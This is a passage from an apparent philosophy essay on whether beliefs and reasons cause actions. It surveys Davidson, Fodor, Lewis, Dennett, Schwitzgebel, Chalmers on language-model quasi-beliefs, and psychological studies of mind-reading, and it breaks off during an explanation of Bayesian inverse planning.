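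A belief is a standing state, and Davidson thought that a state causes an action only with the help of some event. When a driver raises his arm to signal, the event is his noticing that the turn is coming up. Sometimes nobody can identify the event, just as engineers may know that a structural defect brought down a bridge without knowing what finally set off the collapse.

Davidson also saw that causation by a belief and desire isn't enough to make a movement intentional. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) discusses Davidson's example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. The belief and desire have to cause the movement in the right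 way, and philosophers have struggled to say what that way is. Ordinary speakers can't say either, although they see at once that the climber didn't drop the man on purpose.

### Fodor's argument from success

In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru thinks that several philosophers have met Davidson's challenge, but he offers a different argument for Davidson's conclusion that reasons cause actions. People often do what they have reason to do. We would expect this if their reasons cause their actions, but otherwise it looks like an enormous coincidence.

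Fodor argued similarly in *Psychosemantics* (1987), starting from the success of everyday prediction. In his example, a stranger calls him in New York from Arizona and asks whether he would like to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor says yes, and that he will be on the three o'clock flight. The stranger can predict from those few words where Fodor's body will be several days later, and will usually be right. Fodor considered such predictions more reliable than weather forecasts.

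Fodor argued that folk psychology succeeds because it is roughly true. People predict an action by supposing that beliefs and desires combine to cause it, and the simplest explanation of why this works so often is that such states exist and do combine in that way. For Fodor, a state counts as a belief or desire only if it is about something, causes behaviour, and mostly fits the generalisations that people rely on. His argument is the kind that scientists give for things they can't see. It makes its conclusion probable but not certain, because a false theory can also predict well, as Ptolemy's astronomy did when it predicted the positions of the planets fairly well with circles that don't exist.

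Fodor still had to explain how a physical state could cause anything because of what it means. Neurons respond to chemicals and electrical charge, neither of which is about rain. His answer, first set out in *The Language of Thought* (1975), is that the brain contains sentences in an internal code. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that, in Fodor's theory, beliefs, desires and similar attitudes are relations to these sentences, and thinking is a causal process that works on the sentences' form.

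If Fodor is right, the woman who believes it will rain has a sentence in her head that means it will rain. Her brother, who hopes it will rain, has a sentence with the same meaning in his, but their brains use it differently. Hers uses the sentence as a premise in working out what to do, while his treats it as describing something he would welcome. Crane, in *The Language of Thought*, stresses that the theory's supporters mean this literally. They hold that the sentence has a grammar as well as a meaning, though it is made of brain states rather than ink.

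A simple program shows how form can stand in for meaning. Suppose the program stores the strings "IF RAIN THEN WET" and "RAIN", and has a rule to write B whenever it finds both "IF A THEN B" and A. It will write "WET". The program responds only to the shapes of the strings, but its rule never leads from true sentences to a false one. *Does Semantics Run the Psyche* (2015), a critical discussion of *Psychosemantics*, describes Fodor's view in these terms, saying that the content of a belief causes behaviour through a structure that reflects that content.

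One of Fodor's arguments for internal sentences is that thought is systematic. *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* presents this argument using the observation that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", since the two sentences have the same parts. If people who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other, the thoughts must have parts too. This is a good argument that thoughts have structure, but a weaker one that they have the structure of sentences, because a map that can show the church north of the school can also show the school north of the church.

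If there is a language of thought, the everyday sentence fits the internal computation closely. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that every attitude would then have an internal counterpart with a matching relation and content. "Believes" would correspond to the way the woman's brain uses an internal sentence, and "it will rain" to that sentence itself. But the inner-cause view doesn't require a language of thought, since a belief could cause her to take the umbrella whatever its format.

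### Success and correlation

On the neglect view, Fodor explains the success wrongly, because reliable cues would be enough to produce it whether or not anything in the head corresponds to the words. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory account of mind-reading supports Bakker. John predicts that Betty will stop at a red light. He could have inferred this from her belief that stopping is safest and her desire to be safe, or from the generalisation that most drivers stop at red lights. The philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects that people usually rely on such generalisations. A prediction made without appeal to beliefs can't be evidence for them, so some of the success that impressed Fodor may not support his view.

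The lecture is harder to explain in this way. Few people have a rule about what philosophers do after a call from Arizona. The stranger can also predict what would happen if circumstances changed. If he rang back to move the lecture to Wednesday, he would expect Fodor on a later flight, and if Fodor's wife told Fodor that the call had been a hoax, the stranger wouldn't expect him at all. Bakker's driver, who says that her car hates cold mornings, can't make predictions like these. Folk psychology lets people predict the effects of changes they have never seen, and in this respect it is closer to the mechanic's knowledge than Bakker's contrast suggests.

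Correlations also need explaining. Nothing in Fodor's surroundings on Tuesday morning need resemble the telephone call, so something has to preserve a record of the arrangement until then. It could be an entry in his diary, but he would still have to know to consult it, so at least some of what links the call to the flight is in his head.

This is an advantage over simple correlation, but it doesn't fully establish Fodor's view. The stranger's predictions concern what Fodor would do if he heard different things, and nobody has changed one of his beliefs directly. Whatever stores the arrangement might also be so mixed with everything else he knows that no single state did the job of the belief that the lecture is on Tuesday. The success of folk psychology supports the claim that people have inner states that store information and guide action, but it gives less support to the claim that these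 states divide up as everyday words do.

### Lewis's definition of mental terms

If such states exist, we still need to explain how people could name them without knowing what they are. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, begins with a detective telling a group of people that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. He says that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and goes on to describe in detail what all three did. Nobody had used these names before, and the detective doesn't define them, but his listeners understand him because the story gives each name a role. When they discover that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things, and that no other three people did, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

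Lewis treats words such as "belief" and "pain" in the same way. He proposes collecting the platitudes about the causes and effects of mental states, which are the things everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Together these platitudes form a theory, and the mental words get their meaning from their places in it.

A toy theory with two states shows how this works. Call them *r* (for the belief that it will rain) and *d* (for the desire to stay dry), and let the theory T[*r*, *d*] be:

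> Seeing dark clouds causes *r*, and putting on good clothes causes *d*. Together they cause a person to take an umbrella, but neither does so alone.

The next step is to replace the two mental terms with variables, which gives T[*x*, *y*]. Every word that remains is one that people could understand without having any words for mental states. Putting "there are" in front produces what philosophers call the Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey:

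> ∃*x* ∃*y* T[*x*, *y*]

In words, there are two states such that dark clouds cause the first, good clothes cause the second, and the two together cause umbrella-taking. Lewis then defines the terms as names for whatever plays these parts, provided that only one pair does:

> ⟨*r*, *d*⟩ = the one pair ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ such that T[*x*, *y*]

So *r* is the first member of that pair and *d* is the second. Each helps to define the other, but the definition isn't circular, because it introduces both at once without using either.

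Suppose neuroscientists find that dark clouds cause a state N₁, that good clothes cause a state N₂, that the two states together send people to the umbrella stand, and that no other pair of states fits the definition. It follows that *r* is N₁. Lewis insists that this is a deduction from the definition and the discovery, not an assumption made for convenience. It also follows that people who talked about *r* before neuroscience existed were already talking about N₁, though they knew only what it did. Lewis therefore agrees with Bakker that talk of mental states leaves out mechanism, but he makes the omission part of the definition.

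Lewis knew that nobody ever introduced mental words as a theory. He calls Sellars's story about Jones, in which someone does, a myth, but a good one if the words mean what they would have meant had it been true. He admitted that he hadn't tested whether they do. The Stanford entry objects that what ordinary people believe about the mind is an empirical question, and that they may not define mental states by causes and effects at all. They might, for instance, think of pain as essentially a feeling, which only happens to make people wince. By 1994 Lewis accepted that finding the principles of folk psychology takes more than collecting platitudes, because people know those principles only tacitly. Other philosophers deny that words such as "belief" get their reference from a description of causes and effects.

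### When several states fit the role, or none does

Lewis's definition requires that exactly one set of states fits the theory. Lewis says that if two different trios had committed the murder the detective describes, the detective's story would be false and "X" would name nobody.

The toy theory fails this test badly. Dark clouds cause activity in the retina, then in the visual areas, and then further on. Each of these stages, together with *d*, leads to taking the umbrella, so each fits the place of *x*. Adding more platitudes would rule out most of these candidates. If hearing a forecast on the radio also causes *r*, the activity in the retina no longer fits. If *r* also makes people bring in the washing, neither do the stages that only prepare a hand to take an umbrella. Any remaining candidate must lie where the paths from the different causes meet the paths to the different effects.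 A real brain might contain two such states, or none that is separate from its neighbours, but a theory with many platitudes is much less likely than one with few to fit several things by accident.

Different states may also fill the same role in different people. Lewis allows for this by applying the definition to one species, or even one person, at a time. The defined term can then refer to a different state in each case, just as "the mayor" refers to a different person in each town.

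The more platitudes there are, the less likely it is that anything satisfies them all. Lewis therefore asks only that a set of states satisfy most of them. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, he has still named the culprit. In *Naming the Colours* (1997), Lewis says that something may fill the role of a colour imperfectly and still deserve the name quite well. This gives him an answer to one version of Bakker's argument. If people assume that beliefs stand outside the natural order, no brain state fits everything they think about beliefs. But the state that dark skies produce and that sends the woman back for her umbrella could lack that one feature and still be her belief.

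Lewis doesn't say how many platitudes can fail before a word names nothing, and he admits that the idea of a near fit is hard to analyse. On his account, the mental terms either all name something or all name nothing. If nothing in people comes close to fitting the theory, then "belief", "desire" and "pain" name nothing, just as "phlogiston" does, and Churchland was right. Fodor, as quoted by Stich and Ravenscroft, thought that this would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". The fit could also be partial. If the best candidate in the woman's brain did only half of what people say a belief does, two philosophers could agree on every fact about her brain and still disagree about whether she believed it would rain.

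## The view that mental-state talk describes patterns of behaviour or makes commitments

On Lewis's account, someone would have to examine the woman's brain to be sure that she believes it will rain. The pattern and practice views don't require this. On the pattern view, her belief is a pattern in what she does and would do, and on the practice view, her stated reason is a commitment. If either of these views is correct, people can say true things about beliefs and reasons even if nothing in the brain corresponds to those words.

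### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of the pattern view. He distinguished three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will do its job, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside it. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, then predicts that it will do what makes sense given both. The neighbour takes this stance when he sees the grey sky and expects the woman to go back for her umbrella.

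In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) applies all three stances to John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each on or off. At every tick, the same rule updates each cell. If exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, the cell will be on. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it goes off. Anyone who applies this rule to every cell is taking the physical stance and can predict the whole grid perfectly.

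A group of five cells called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, and a different group, called an eater, destroys gliders that run into it. Someone who knows about gliders and eaters can take the design stance and predict much of what will happen without calculating individual cells, although stray debris may make her predictions wrong. In principle, she could build a general-purpose computer from such parts, on a grid of about ten trillion cells, and have it play chess. An observer who knew how to read chess moves off the grid could then take the intentional stance and predict the grid's future by working out White's best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

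### When a pattern is real

Dennett adapts a test for real patterns from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's work on randomness. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list of the data, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. This is his answer to a sceptic who might say that the observer reads the chess into the grid, as people see faces in clouds.

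Dennett illustrates this with pictures of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black bars. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If stating the rule for the bars and the number of exceptions takes 100 bits, then a picture with no exceptions can be sent in 100 bits.

Now suppose that a faulty printer flips some dots at random. To send an exact copy, the sender must also say which dots break the rule. She could list their positions at ten bits each, since ten yes-or-no choices are enough to pick out any one of 1,024 positions. A better method is to number all the possible sets of exceptions and send only the number of the right set. There are about 2⁴¹⁸ ways to choose 90 dots from 900, so 418 bits are enough to say which 90 are wrong. The full message then has the following length in bits:

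| Dots flipped | Rule and list of positions | Rule and number of the set | Dot by dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 190 | about 170 | 900 |
| 90 (10%) | 1,000 | about 520 | 900 |
| 225 (25%) | 2,350 | about 825 | 900 |
| 450 (50%) | 4,600 | about 995 | 900 |

The rule still saves space when a quarter of the dots are wrong, though a sender who knew only the first method would think it useless. It saves nothing when half are wrong, because no trace of the bars remains. Dennett's set of pictures includes one like this, made by the same program as the others but with more noise.

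People who only want to predict can use a much shorter description, because they can ignore the exceptions and accept some mistakes. Dennett thinks folk psychology works like this. It is easy to predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, but hopeless to do it by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles. Nobody has counted the bits in a human life, so the comparison with the dots is only an analogy. But the description is clearly far shorter, and the predictions are good enough that Dennett thinks the pattern is real.

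Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity helps us predict whether the chair will tip over, even though we couldn't find it by sawing the chair open. A ring's is in the empty space in the middle. Dennett contrasts these with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. He thinks a belief is as real as a centre of gravity, and that it's a mistake to demand more.

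Fodor could accept that the pattern is real and say that sentences in the head produce it. Dennett uses further pictures to show that a clear pattern can also come from a process that never contained a clean copy of it. He scattered black dots loosely around five centres, then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots and made them all match the majority, and fairly sharp bars appeared. He suggests that language sharpens thought in a similar way. The woman's expectations about the weather may be vague and spread across much of her brain, but she has to answer the neighbour in words, and "I think it's going to rain" is more definite than whatever produced it. The pictures show that a clear pattern in behaviour is weak evidence for an equally clear one in the brain, though they don't show that people work this way.

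In *Interpretivism*, Byrne finds in both Dennett and Davidson something like the claim that there is no gap between our best judgements of what someone believes and what she does believe. He illustrates this with an Ideal Interpreter who can discover exactly what anyone believes and wants. But Dennett thinks two excellent interpreters could disagree. In his example, Brown and Jones use different accounts of Ella's beliefs, and both predict her behaviour well over many years, each treating his own failures as noise. They may even disagree about whether she will decide to kill herself. Dennett says there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, a consequence of the pattern view that many people will find hard to accept.

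He admits that the details of what happened in Ella just before she acted would have favoured one interpreter, but he replies that anyone who looked at those details would have left the intentional stance for another. This is consistent, but it implies that facts about her brain can settle what she is about to do without settling what she believed. An inner-cause theorist will think those facts settle both.

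### Dispositions and quasi-beliefs

Ryle had already defended a version of the pattern view. Curry explains that Ryle contrasted two answers to the question of why a glass broke. "Because a stone hit it" gives an event that caused the breakage, whereas "because it was brittle" describes what sort of thing the glass is and what it would do if struck. Ryle thought beliefs explain actions in the second way.

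Robert Stalnaker made the idea more precise in 1984. According to his definition, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Taking an umbrella would satisfy the woman's desire to stay dry if it rained, so her disposition to take one is part of believing that it will rain.

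Stalnaker defines desire in terms of belief as well, so one action can fit many combinations of the two. The woman may expect rain and want to stay dry, or she may think umbrellas attract rain and want to get wet. Observing her for longer would help, but a strange enough set of beliefs could still explain everything she did. Dennett's method deals with this by assuming she is rational. Someone with her experience has no reason to think umbrellas attract rain, so an interpreter shouldn't attribute that belief to her without strong evidence.

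Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, holds that believing something involves dispositions to think and feel in certain ways, as well as to behave in certain ways. Someone who believes it will rain would tend to conclude that the picnic is off, and to feel surprised if the sky cleared. These dispositions hold only other things being equal. For example, she might not mention the rain if she didn't want to disappoint her children.

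Schwitzgebel's account handles mixed cases well. Suppose a man has moved his cups to a new cupboard. He gives the right answer when asked where they are, but every morning he reaches for the old cupboard. An inner-cause theorist has to ask whether a particular state is present in him. Schwitzgebel can say that the man has some of the dispositions that go with believing the cups are in the new cupboard and lacks others, and that once someone has listed them, there is no further question about whether he really believes it.

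Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, goes further in separating everyday beliefs from states of the brain. Two surfaces can reflect different mixtures of light and look the same colour, and one surface can look different in different surroundings. Curry argues that the beliefs people attribute to each other likewise don't correspond one-to-one with the inner states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs. Two people might share an everyday belief without sharing an inner state, or the other way round. He thinks that everyday beliefs, like colours, evolved as signs useful in a particular environment. His view resembles Bakker's, but Curry takes it as a reason to study the two kinds of belief separately and doesn't conclude that the everyday kind is an illusion.

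In *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, Dewhurst argues that this kind of separation protects folk psychology from discoveries about the brain. Brain imaging studies have linked one small region, the left posterior lateral fusiform, with reading words, recognising what animals look like, and handling information from sight and touch, so "reading" doesn't describe everything the region does. Dewhurst replies that everyday words describe the behaviour of whole people, so they need not match the way the brain divides its work. If he is right, Churchland was comparing two things that don't compete when he compared folk psychology with neuroscience.

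Language models make the issue more pressing, because they produce much of the behaviour without a human brain. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers proposes that they have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if an interpreter could make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as having the corresponding belief. If a model writes a program full of Linux commands, we can say that it quasi-believes the user has a Linux machine, and leave open whether it believes anything. Models sometimes contradict themselves, but Chalmers thinks their behaviour is consistent enough for this way of talking to work.

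Dennett could define belief itself in the same way, so for him "quasi" would add nothing. For Fodor, it would leave open whether the model has beliefs, which only an examination of its internals could settle. The term is useful because both can accept it, as long as nobody infers from "this model has quasi-beliefs" that it has only quasi-beliefs, which would need a separate argument.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the definition is too broad. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, often turned a user's statement into a question, so someone could say that it quasi-desired to know more about the user. Congdon feels that a language model differs from ELIZA in kind, and he thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide which systems have real mental states. Dennett's test explains part of the difference. ELIZA's rules are so short that anyone can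 predict its replies better by reading them than by treating it as curious. No one can yet predict a large language model's replies from its internal workings in this way. But Dennett's test makes the difference depend on which description is more useful, and Congdon wants to know about the system itself.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that raises the same difficulty more sharply. Its programmers write out every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a conversation on its list that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. The person typing would think they were talking to someone intelligent. Block thought the machine had no intelligence, because its programmers had done all the thinking. If he is right, whether something thinks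 depends on how it produces its behaviour, and two systems can behave alike even though only one of them thinks.

Dennett replied that nobody could build such a machine. If a person can say any of 1,000 sensible things at each turn, a conversation of thirty turns can go in 10⁹⁰ ways, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that could keep up an hour of conversation would have to work out its answers from a much smaller store of information. This is a good reason to doubt that a fluent talker is a lookup table, and it applies to language models, which are far too small to store every conversation they can have. But Block was asking what thinking is. If being a thinker is nothing more than behaving like one, the machine would think if it existed, even though nobody could build it.

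A defender of the pattern view can accept that the machine would have beliefs. Most people find that incredible, although they may not be imagining a list as long as 10⁹⁰ conversations. Schwitzgebel can instead deny that the machine has beliefs, because his pattern includes dispositions to think and feel. The machine only searches a list between lines of conversation, so it presumably never draws a silent conclusion or feels surprised.

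Schwitzgebel's reply seems better, but it makes what happens inside the machine matter. A pattern theorist who gives this reply agrees with Block that outward behaviour isn't enough, but isn't committed to Fodor's view that a system has a separate internal part for each of its beliefs. A system could draw conclusions and feel surprise without such parts.

### Whether the stance itself needs explaining

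Bakker complains that Dennett uses the intentional stance to explain minds but never explains the stance. In *Dennett's Black Boxes (Or, Meaning Naturalized)* (2016), Bakker discusses Dennett's fable about scientists who find two boxes joined by a wire. One has two buttons, alpha and beta, and the other has a red, a green and a yellow light. Alpha always turns on the red light and beta the green, but if the scientists interfere with the signal, the yellow light comes on. They open the boxes and trace every electrical event inside, but still can't explain why alpha always turns on the red light.

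The two hackers who built the boxes then explain that each contains a computer with a store of facts, one in English and the other in Swedish. Alpha makes the first box send a true sentence, and beta makes it send a false one. The second box checks the sentence against its facts and shows red if they agree, green if they disagree, and yellow if it can't interpret the message. Dennett concludes that the scientists had missed a causal regularity that they could see only by thinking about truth and meaning.

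Bakker replies that the hackers' explanation works only because they and the scientists share so much background. If aliens had built the boxes, their explanation would have been another puzzle for the scientists. He takes this to show that the intentional stance is a collection of heuristics that respond to shared cues. A proper theory would identify those heuristics and explain how they work and when they fail, but Dennett treats taking a stance as needing no further explanation. Dennett also describes physics as a stance, and Bakker thinks this hides the difference between thinking that has access to causes and thinking that doesn't. The hackers have told the scientists what the lights mean, but it is still an open question how a machine could mean anything.

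Dennett could agree with much of this. In *Real Patterns* he says that evolution and culture have settled how much accuracy people give up for speed when they interpret each other, so he already thinks of the intentional stance as a shortcut. But a shortcut can detect something real. He doesn't mention anyone's cues in his test for a pattern, and the regularity in the alien boxes would exist even if no human ever found it.

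Dennett can also defend the claim that meaning makes a causal difference. Suppose a restaurant puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign should draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people can read it, and changing its meaning should affect the crowd more than changing its typeface. An experimenter could test this by varying the signs and counting the people, just as scientists test many other kinds of causes.

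Bakker is right that "people take the intentional stance" is a poor explanation of how people read minds, and the psychology of mind-reading would be a better place to look for one. But this isn't evidence against the pattern being real. A cue is useful only if it correlates with something, so Bakker also has to say what the cues of folk psychology correlate with. Dennett has an answer, and Bakker would need to show that a better one leaves beliefs out.

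### Giving reasons

The practice view starts with what people are doing when they talk about reasons. In the 1956 work that contains the story of Jones, Sellars said that to call a state knowledge is to place it in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say. A rain sensor on a windscreen responds to rain quite reliably, but it would be silly to ask it how it knows. If the woman says that it's going to rain, the neighbour can ask her how she knows. She has also given up the right to tell him that his washing will be dry by evening. Even a complete list of the causes of her remark would leave out whether she was entitled to make it.

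A court of appeal illustrates the difference between a reason and a cause. Suppose five judges vote to allow an appeal, and one writes an opinion for them all. The opinion gives the reasons for the decision, and lower courts have to follow them. One judge may have voted that way because he disliked the prosecutor, and another because she wanted to go home. This would be a scandal if it came out, but nobody reads the opinion as an account of what caused each judge's vote. The stated reasons are apt if they justify the decision, and they bind the court because it has formally adopted them.

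Ordinary reasons can work like this too. Suppose a manager lets Anna take the first week of August off and says Anna asked first. That is a good reason, and the manager will have to apply it if Ben asks first next year. It would be just as good and binding if the manager had approved the request without thinking and come up with the reason only when Ben complained. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whom Dennett quotes, made a similar point about Aristotle's account of practical reasoning. She said the account would be absurd as a description of what usually goes through people's minds, and that it is interesting because it reveals an order in what they do.

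Psychologists have found some support for this. According to Curry, research by Bertram Malle and his colleagues shows that people explain intentional actions partly to say whether someone was justified, to decide whether to blame him, and to look good themselves. Citing a mere cause wouldn't serve any of these purposes. Malle nevertheless thinks that people also regard reasons as causes, and one remark can both justify an action and explain how it came about.

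Davidson's challenge was to say what "because" means when the woman has two reasons for taking the umbrella and acts on only one. A defender of the practice view can say that the two reasons set different standards for what she does next. If she took it to return it to her sister, she fails by bringing it home and owes her sister an apology. If she took it because of the rain, she intended to bring it home. On this account, the neighbour who says "because" is saying which standard applies. The answer works even if she would have taken the umbrella anyway, the case that gave Ryle's followers trouble.

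But something must determine which standard applies. If the speaker's own statement determined it, nobody could be wrong about their own reasons. Suppose an employer turns down an applicant because of her accent, but sincerely says it was because she lacked a certificate. The practice view explains well why his statement matters. He has committed himself to turning down other people without the certificate, and if he hires one, the first applicant can hold him to what he said. But her complaint will be that the certificate was never the real reason, meaning that it made no difference to his decision. People who give each other reasons care about causes, and they use evidence about causes to criticise each other. So the practice view can't replace Davidson's account. It adds that a reason can be apt and binding even when it didn't produce the action, and that a listener who wants to know what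 did produce it has to ask separately. The same is true of the explanations that language models give for their answers.

### How talk about minds changes them

In "The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology" (2007), the philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that folk psychology regulates people as well as describing them. On her account, people learn as children to behave in ways that others can make sense of, and they work to live up to what they say about themselves. Someone who tells her friends that she thinks flying is wrong knows that she has given them a reason to object if she books a flight. If she then takes the train, her statement about herself is true partly because she made it true. This would explain some of people's authority about their own minds without giving them any view of what happens inside.

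It also suggests another reason why the stranger from Arizona could predict Fodor's movements. Unlike the weather, Fodor had a reason to do what was predicted, because he had given his word and adults who often break their word are soon criticised for it.

In *Mindshaping* (2013), Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that mind-reading would be too difficult if people weren't already alike, because any action fits countless combinations of beliefs and desires. People become alike by imitating and teaching each other, telling the same stories, and punishing those who break the rules. He thinks this shaping of minds came before sophisticated mind-reading and made it possible, much as a rule about which side of the road to use lets us predict other drivers without wondering what they think. A father who tells his son "You don't really want to hit your sister" misdescribes the boy's present desires but may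 influence his later ones.

Curry mentions findings that fit this picture. Conversations with parents about how actions depend on beliefs affect how soon children pass false-belief tests, while conversations about physical causes don't make them pass sooner. But these findings don't show whether children are learning a theory of other people or learning to become the kind of people the theory fits.

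Neither account eliminates inner causes, since something in Fodor's head must still preserve the arrangement until Tuesday. If people spend years adjusting themselves to fit what others say about beliefs and desires, their brains might even develop states that match those words better than they otherwise would. McGeer and Zawidzki offer an explanation of why people are predictable that doesn't assume such states from the start. This weakens Fodor's argument from success but doesn't refute his conclusion.

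### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan, in her book *Deflating Mental Representation*, allows that internal computation explains behaviour but denies that the explanation includes what a belief is about, such as rain. On her account, a computational theory in cognitive science describes causal processes in mathematical terms. Scientists then add an “intentional gloss”, a description of what the system's states represent. The gloss connects the theory to the questions people wanted to answer, but it doesn't commit anyone to treating representation as a further ingredient of the brain. Mazviita Chirimuuta describes and criticises Egan's view in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*.

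For example, a frog may snap at small dark moving things. A full theory of its visual system would describe the signals that reach the frog's brain, what the brain computes from them, and how the result moves its tongue. Someone who wants to know how the frog feeds itself may say that one of its states represents flies, while someone studying its eyesight may say that the same state represents small dark moving things. The mathematics and the causes are the same in both descriptions. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet, it has made a mistake only on the first description.

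In the case of the woman with the umbrella, "she believes it will rain" might then pick out a real computational state, while the words "it will rain" would belong to the gloss. Egan could therefore accept much of what Lewis says about reference and some of what Bakker says about meaning. Unlike Bakker, she thinks scientists can legitimately use the gloss, as long as they don't mistake it for part of the mechanism. But she has some sympathy with eliminativists, because she thinks notions such as representation will eventually drop out of a complete scientific explanation.

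Chirimuuta agrees with Egan that attempts to reduce meaning to causal relations may be doomed, but thinks Egan draws the wrong conclusion from this. When scientists set out to describe only causes, their theories leave out meaning, but that omission is not evidence that meaning does not exist. Chirimuuta concludes that talk of meaning and justification can belong to the space of reasons without support from neuroscience.

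Her argument shows that we can't conclude something doesn't exist just because science doesn't mention it. It works less well as a defence of keeping the two kinds of talk apart, because the rejected applicant, who wants to know whether the certificate made any difference, is asking for both a reason and a cause.

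## How far everyday mind-reading relies on simple cues

Bakker's argument starts from the claim, which psychologists can test, that people understand each other through a few cues. When the neighbour sees the woman's glance at the sky and her hand on the umbrella, he might apply a rule that takes him straight from those signs to "she expects rain". Or he might have a rough idea of how beliefs and desires lead people to act, and use the signs to work out what she believes and wants. Only the first method would make mind-reading as shallow as Bakker says.

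### Shapes, computers and insects

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. When asked to write down what happened, only one student described the film in geometric terms. Nearly all the others wrote about people, often two men fighting over a woman. The shapes had no faces, voices or limbs, so their movements were enough to prompt stories about minds.

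The film shows that people can attribute motives after seeing very little, but it doesn't show how they do it. A student who wrote that the big triangle was chasing the small one may have applied a rule that whatever follows a fleeing thing is chasing it, or he may have asked himself what a creature would have to want to move like that.

Fifty years later, an experiment suggested that people even respond socially to a desktop computer. A computer taught Stanford students some facts about American life, tested them, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated its performance, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. People tend to rate an interviewer more kindly to her face, and these students seemed to do the same with the computer. On an index out of ten, the average rating was 5.6 from students who used the same machine and 4.5 from those who used the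 other one. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed this and similar experiments and concluded that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly".

The experimenters' explanation was close to Bakker's. Human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, so a machine that gives similar cues sets off the same responses. If that is right, the effect shouldn't fade in a generation. But the original experiment had only ten people in each group, and when Heyselaar (2023) repeated it with 132 people in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, both groups gave the computer the same score, 5.7.

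*Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, still respond to computers socially, while those aged 18 to 29 don't. This suggests that the original comparison found a real effect, despite including only twenty people, and that people who grow up with computers stop responding this way. Heyselaar mentions another possibility, that participants were polite on both machines because people now assume all computers are connected. If familiarity is the explanation, people respond to cues even where the cues mean nothing, as Bakker would expect, but they can learn to stop.

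Arico, Fiala and colleagues (2011), in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*, tried to identify some of the cues. In their model, people are automatically inclined to attribute conscious states to anything that has simple features such as eyes, a distinctive way of moving, or behaviour that responds to others. To test the model, they had participants decide quickly whether various mental properties applied to insects, plants, artefacts and other things. Participants attributed conscious states only to the kinds of thing that typically have these features. They also took longer to deny conscious states to those things. The model predicted this delay because participants would first have to overcome an inclination to say yes.

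The delay may instead occur because whether an ant feels pain is a harder question than whether a spoon does, so people need longer to think. The experiment is also more about consciousness than belief, and someone can be sure that a dog is in pain without having any idea what it believes.

Adleberg, in *The Thought Experiments Are Rigged*, uses this model to argue that people who understand a system as a mechanism are unlikely to understand it as an agent. Bakker needs something like this to support his claim that causal knowledge disrupts folk psychology. But Adleberg is writing about thought experiments on consciousness, which often involve strange mechanisms and are very different from everyday cases, such as a teacher learning why a pupil is restless.

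### Reasoning backwards from an action

Someone who plans works out what to do from what she believes and wants. On the rival account, called inverse planning, an observer reasons in the opposite direction, from what someone did to the beliefs and desires that would have led her to do it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed a mathematical version in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), and Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested a fuller version in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017).

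The mathematics is Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. Here each hypothesis is a pair, a belief *B* and a desire *D*, and the evidence is an action *A*:

> Pr(*B*, *D* | *A*) ∝ Pr(*A* | *B*, *D*) × Pr(*B*, *D*)

The left side is how probable the belief and desire are, as a pair, once the observer has seen the action. It is proportional to (∝) how probable the action would be for someone with that pair, multiplied by how probable the pair was beforehand.

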